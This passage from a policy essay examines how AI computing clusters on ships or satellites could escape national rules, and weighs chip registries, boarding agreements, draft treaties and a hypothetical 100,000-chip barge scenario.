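2. Each seller reports who bought the chip. Belfield suggests starting with six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
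3. The owner of a large cluster registers it with a government that meets the agency's standards.
4. Sellers refuse chips, spare parts and repairs to any unregistered cluster.
5. Auditors check a random sample of chips, and the last recorded holder is responsible for any that are missing.

The third and fourth steps go beyond Belfield's proposal, which deals with importing countries. For the audits, Avellar and Grunewald consider checks by exporters and accredited private auditors as well as by the US export control bureau.

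The main weakness of a registry of new chips is that it would not track existing ones, which are equivalent to about 20 million H100s. A private buyer who wanted 100,000 would need only 0.5% of them. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing chips too. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s, but that the search might become quite difficult for sites with fewer than 100.

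**How soon a cut-off cluster falls behind.** Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon overtake them. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s, can buy no more, and loses 9% a year to failures. About 83,000 would still work after two years. If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year over that time, the cluster's largest possible run would shrink by a factor of 30 relative to the frontier.

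As with BlueSea, though, more efficient training would let the cluster produce better models even as it fell behind. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the remaining chips could match a run that would have needed seven times as much compute two years earlier. To slow this improvement, Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research.

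Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. If each were half as fast as an H100, nine weeks of shipments would match the computing power of 100,000 H100s. A private buyer might struggle to get these chips because Chinese companies want them, but the Chinese government could direct them to a project it favoured.

A lasting ban would therefore need China's cooperation. Scher and colleagues make China a founding member of their proposed agreement, while Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make verification easier because fewer governments have to take part. That advantage could fade if chip production spreads to more countries, which Ansari warns could happen before engineers have finished the most useful monitoring hardware.

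### Pressure on states and companies

A flag state may give up a platform if keeping it becomes expensive. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Other countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. This approach would work well for flag states because the organisation could assess a registry's rules without boarding every ship.

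The import ban is harder to enforce. A customs officer can't tell which AI model helped design a machine part, and a private group that trains a model for its own use may export nothing. A broader threat to the flag state's trade would be easier to carry out, but it would also punish people who had nothing to do with the platform.

Countries can refuse port entry to a platform or to the tankers and crew boats that serve it. The platform might not need to call at a port during a run, so refusing entry would be most useful against its suppliers, which have other customers and would lose business if several countries turned them away.

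Insurers could have more influence over a commercial owner. The 12 mutual insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and a bank that lends for a platform normally requires insurance. But many sanctioned tankers have kept sailing with other insurers or doubtful cover. Refusing insurance would probably stop a project that depends on loans, but not one that a government or a very rich person can pay for outright.

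Banks can do the most to stop a cluster before its owner has paid for the chips. The United States can freeze assets and block dollar payments as soon as it puts a company on its sanctions list. If the chips are already aboard, the owner may need little more from a bank until the training run is over.

For clusters in orbit, launch companies would be the obvious place to enforce controls. Tokos notes that even OneWeb and Amazon Leo, the main rivals of SpaceX's Starlink, depend on SpaceX to launch their satellites. The US government could therefore keep many clusters out of orbit by refusing launch licences. But LaRivee and Petit report in *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (2026) that Chinese launch services are gaining market share. They also worry about foreign influence over US space companies. Gulf investors reportedly bought $15–17 billion of SpaceX's shares in its June offering,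 and some have also funded Chinese space companies. LaRivee and Petit recommend stricter security reviews of such investments, though they acknowledge that a stake doesn't give an investor explicit control over the satellites or their data.

**Prosecuting a state's own citizens.** The 1965 agreement against pirate radio punished people who supplied the ships, and a similar rule could apply to engineers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind Scher and colleagues' draft, wants to criminalize helping with banned AI research anywhere in the world. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI says the ban would cover people who "fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip" such research, and would still apply to them if they moved abroad.

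This could be a serious deterrent, because few people know how to run a frontier training project and most of them have homes and families in countries that could prosecute them. It would be less of a deterrent to an engineer who stayed in a country that refused extradition. MIRI would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for others to hire.

### Boarding agreements

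In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the *So San*, an unflagged ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen under sacks of cement. The navy had grounds to board it, but the United States concluded that nobody could legally seize the missiles, and the ship continued to Yemen. The following year the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which more than 100 countries now cooperate against shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials.

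The initiative does not create a right to board foreign ships, so the United States has made separate agreements with 11 flag states. They include Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage. Under the Liberian agreement, the US Navy asks Liberia to confirm a ship's nationality and allow a boarding. If Liberia doesn't respond within two hours, the navy may treat that as consent.

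These agreements are a useful model, although they don't cover AI chips. A similar agreement for computing clusters could allow boarding when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a ship carries more than a set number of unregistered chips. The boarding party could count the chips and check their serial numbers against a registry without examining the owner's code.

The agreement should also say whether officers may stop the chips immediately. In a weapons case, they can hold the ship and its missiles while the flag state decides what to do, but a training run would continue during the wait. Pausing a run by mistake would be fairly cheap, since the owner could restart it from a saved copy. If a $3 billion cluster has a useful life of four years, a lost day is worth about $2 million, which the boarding state could pay in compensation.

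Flag states can still refuse to cooperate. In November 2020, German soldiers enforcing a UN arms embargo on Libya boarded the Turkish freighter *Roseline A* after Turkey had not replied to their request in time. When Turkey objected, they stopped the search and left. The soldiers had a mandate from the Security Council, which a mission against a computing cluster would probably lack. A platform's owner could also choose a flag state that has never signed a boarding agreement.

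### Draft treaties and inspection agencies

Belfield's International AI Agency would develop safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear energy. It would begin with work that governments and companies already do, such as testing models, and might later inspect data centres. Progress could be slow, since governments took 13 years after the IAEA's founding in 1957 to agree on its model for inspections.

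Scher and colleagues' draft is much more ambitious. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also sought a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The 2025 draft has 15 articles and an explanation of each. Its main provisions are:

- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and on further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP;
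- monitoring and advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP;
- declared, monitored sites for every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s;
- 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, with approval from the treaty's technical body; and
- inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council.

BlueSea's 10,000 chips could perform 34 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

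The draft's articles on training, chips, inspections and force have no special provisions for ships or satellites. The closest clause is Article VI, paragraph 4(c), under which the sale of chips to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State has a presumption of denial". This would cover a company based in a country that had not joined. It is less clear whether it would cover a member-state company that wanted to put its chips on the high seas, though the technical body would still have to approve the move.

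Other provisions would apply indirectly. Members must declare every large cluster "within their jurisdiction", which includes the ships and satellites they have registered. Even one of Panthalassa's planned 150-chip nodes would count as large. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours of leaving an airport with scheduled international flights. A boat doing 20 knots covers 240 nautical miles in that time. A member that adopted this condition could not allow a large cluster in the middle of the Pacific or in orbit.

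The inspection clause would work badly at sea because it requires "the nation in which the site is present" to grant access, and a platform on the high seas isn't in any nation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based the clause, avoids this problem by also allowing inspections "in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of a member. The same wording would cover members' ships and probably their satellites, although inspectors couldn't visit a satellite.

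Inspectors could do some of their work before a platform left port. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adapting the IAEA's practice of comparing a site's design with what its owner built, to check for hidden rooms. An inspector in a shipyard could make the same comparison, record the chips, and install sealed cameras.

**Ships from countries outside the treaty.** Article XII would allow members to take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, whether or not their country had joined. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Members should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would not have to enforce the ban against outsiders, but must not obstruct reasonable efforts to do so.

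A treaty can't take away the rights of a country that has not joined it. If members seized a platform registered in such a country, that country could still call the seizure illegal. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. Members would have to argue that they could not safely wait for the finished model.

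A less confrontational option is to sell outsiders chips designed to enforce the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure hardware could show that chips outside the member states were not being used for malicious purposes. This would suit a remote platform, but the FlexHEG hardware it requires does not exist yet.

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The United States and China might use their channel to raise concerns about a suspicious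 platform, but neither initiative gives anyone the power to inspect or board one.

### A 100,000-chip platform under a lenient flag

Suppose a private Swiss company wants to train a frontier model on a barge carrying 100,000 H100s. The chips cost $3 billion and, with cooling, need about 140 megawatts. A shipyard on Spain's Atlantic coast builds the barge, and a small country with no AI law registers it. The company has no Chinese customers. In 100 days, the barge could perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 took to train.

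| Stage | Who could act | Authority | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | US Commerce Department, banks | Export licences, sanctions | Days, if they know the plan |
| Shipping | Spain, insurers | Export and port controls, insurance contracts | Hours to weeks |
| Power-up | Flag state, a navy with its consent, Switzerland | Flag-state jurisdiction, boarding agreement, orders to the owner | Days to months |
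| Connection | SpaceX, US government | Service contract, US regulation | Minutes to days |
| Chip replacement | Chip makers, ports | Supply ban | Months to years |

**Purchase.** The order would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, so Nvidia and the server makers would notice it. Section 744.24 would not apply without a customer from a covered country, but the Commerce Department could still require a licence for this sale by writing to the supplier, as it did with Anthropic's models. The buyer might say, however, that the servers were for an ordinary data centre in Spain. Officials have the legal power to act within days, but they took about two years to use it with Megaspeed, and a similar delay here would make it of little use.

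**Shipping.** While the barge is in the shipyard, Spanish police can board it whenever Spanish law allows. When public security is at stake, EU rules let a member country require an export licence for civilian goods with military uses, even if they are not on the common control list. Port inspectors can detain an unsafe vessel. A tug pulling the barge at 5 knots would leave Spain's territorial sea in less than two and a half hours and its exclusive economic zone in 40 hours. Spain might struggle to show that a barge passing through that zone was an installation it could control.

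**Power-up.** At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the barge would pass the following thresholds:

- 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, after 7 hours;
- 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, after about 3 days; and
- 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for frontier models, after 29 days.

Even an inspection within 24 hours would be too late for the first of these. If the flag state had signed a boarding agreement like Liberia's, a warship 1,000 nautical miles away could arrive in about two days at 20 knots, before the run reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Without an agreement, diplomats would have to persuade the flag state to consent or to remove the barge from its register. If that took a month, the run would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Switzerland could meanwhile order its company to stop, freeze its accounts and prosecute its managers, but somebody on the barge would still have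 to switch off the chips.

**Connection.** If the barge used Starlink, SpaceX could disconnect it in minutes. This would not stop the training, because all the chips are on board and communicate by cable. It would prevent engineers on shore from supervising the run, but the owner could put a few engineers on the barge in advance. Disconnection would be more effective after training, when the owner wanted to sell access to the model, although someone could still take the model ashore on a drive.

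**Chip replacement.** At a failure rate of 9% a year, 2,500 spares costing $75 million would let the owner finish the first run without another delivery. A supply ban would therefore do more to prevent a second, larger project than to stop the first run.

Officials can stop the run most reliably before the barge leaves Spain, while a government still has territorial jurisdiction over it. Requiring large clusters to be registered before the chips are installed would help them act in time. Once the barge is at sea, stopping the run depends mainly on whether the flag state has agreed in advance to boardings.

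### Objections to controlling compute

International controls could give a few governments and companies too much power. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council. Either could veto the technical body's decisions or block inspections, including those of its own data centres. Countries that depend on American technology already have reason for concern. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* argues that US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that even allied institutions could lose access overnight.

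Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They think that if a private company built superintelligence and managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. They also say that more countries could join the council. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close. People who doubt that it is will be less willing to let two governments decide how everyone else may use their chips, especially since adding a third would require both to agree.

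**Civil liberties.** Scher and colleagues argue that few individuals would notice a limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But the limit might have to fall as training became more efficient. At the rate they cite, the same training would need a twenty-seventh as much compute after three years, so an equivalent limit would be less than one H100. They consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable, and propose restricting research partly to avoid it.

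The research restrictions could be the greater threat to freedom, because they would affect what people may teach and publish, and inspectors would interview researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and compare the restrictions with existing ones on nuclear research. They also propose legal protection and asylum for whistleblowers. Still, it would be difficult to separate banned research from permitted research, because an improvement that makes a harmless model cheaper can also make a dangerous one possible.

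Most countries have few AI chips to govern. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted the places where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered computing services in October 2023. Only 30 countries and territories had a location with suitable AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 locations, and H100s were available only in the United States and the Netherlands. The count left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips, and many data centres have opened since. But a government with no large data centres on its territory still has little influence over how others use them.

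Belfield acknowledges that a Secure Chips Agreement could divide countries into privileged and excluded groups, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but notes that export controls already exclude some countries and that the agreement would at least offer them a way back. The proposed agency would also be required to share the benefits of AI. The IAEA has a similar double role, and 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it. MIRI would give poorer countries technical help and supervised use of other countries' clusters. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, goes further, asking for development aid to include computing power and for money to help developing countries take part in negotiations. Without a budget for these measures, poorer countries might reasonably see a new treaty as a promise to give up chips they had never been able to buy.

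**Escalation.** A government might defend a platform that another country tried to seize, as Russia defended a tanker near Estonia. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty tries to prevent retaliation by having members agree not to treat justified Protective Actions as acts of aggression. But the most likely targets are countries outside the treaty, which would not be bound by that agreement.

The draft allows force only as a necessary and proportionate last resort, with a public explanation and a stated condition for stopping. Force at sea would also endanger fewer bystanders than an attack on a data centre near a city. These limits might keep a confrontation with a private owner fairly small, but they would do much less to contain one if the platform belonged to a nuclear-armed state.

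**The wrong target.** Many more chips are within the territory of lenient or hostile states than in international waters. Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 650,000 H100s abroad, while nobody has yet opened a commercial data centre on the high seas. MIRI's own discussion of countries that refuse to join concentrates on their governments, researchers and chip supplies. Even a state that wanted to use the ocean might prefer the seabed in its own waters, the possibility examined in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

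The objection is right about where governments should spend most of their money and attention. However, extending an export rule to the high seas or an inspection clause to registered ships would take only a few words. It would be easier now than after companies had invested billions of dollars in floating data centres and flag states had come to depend on the fees.
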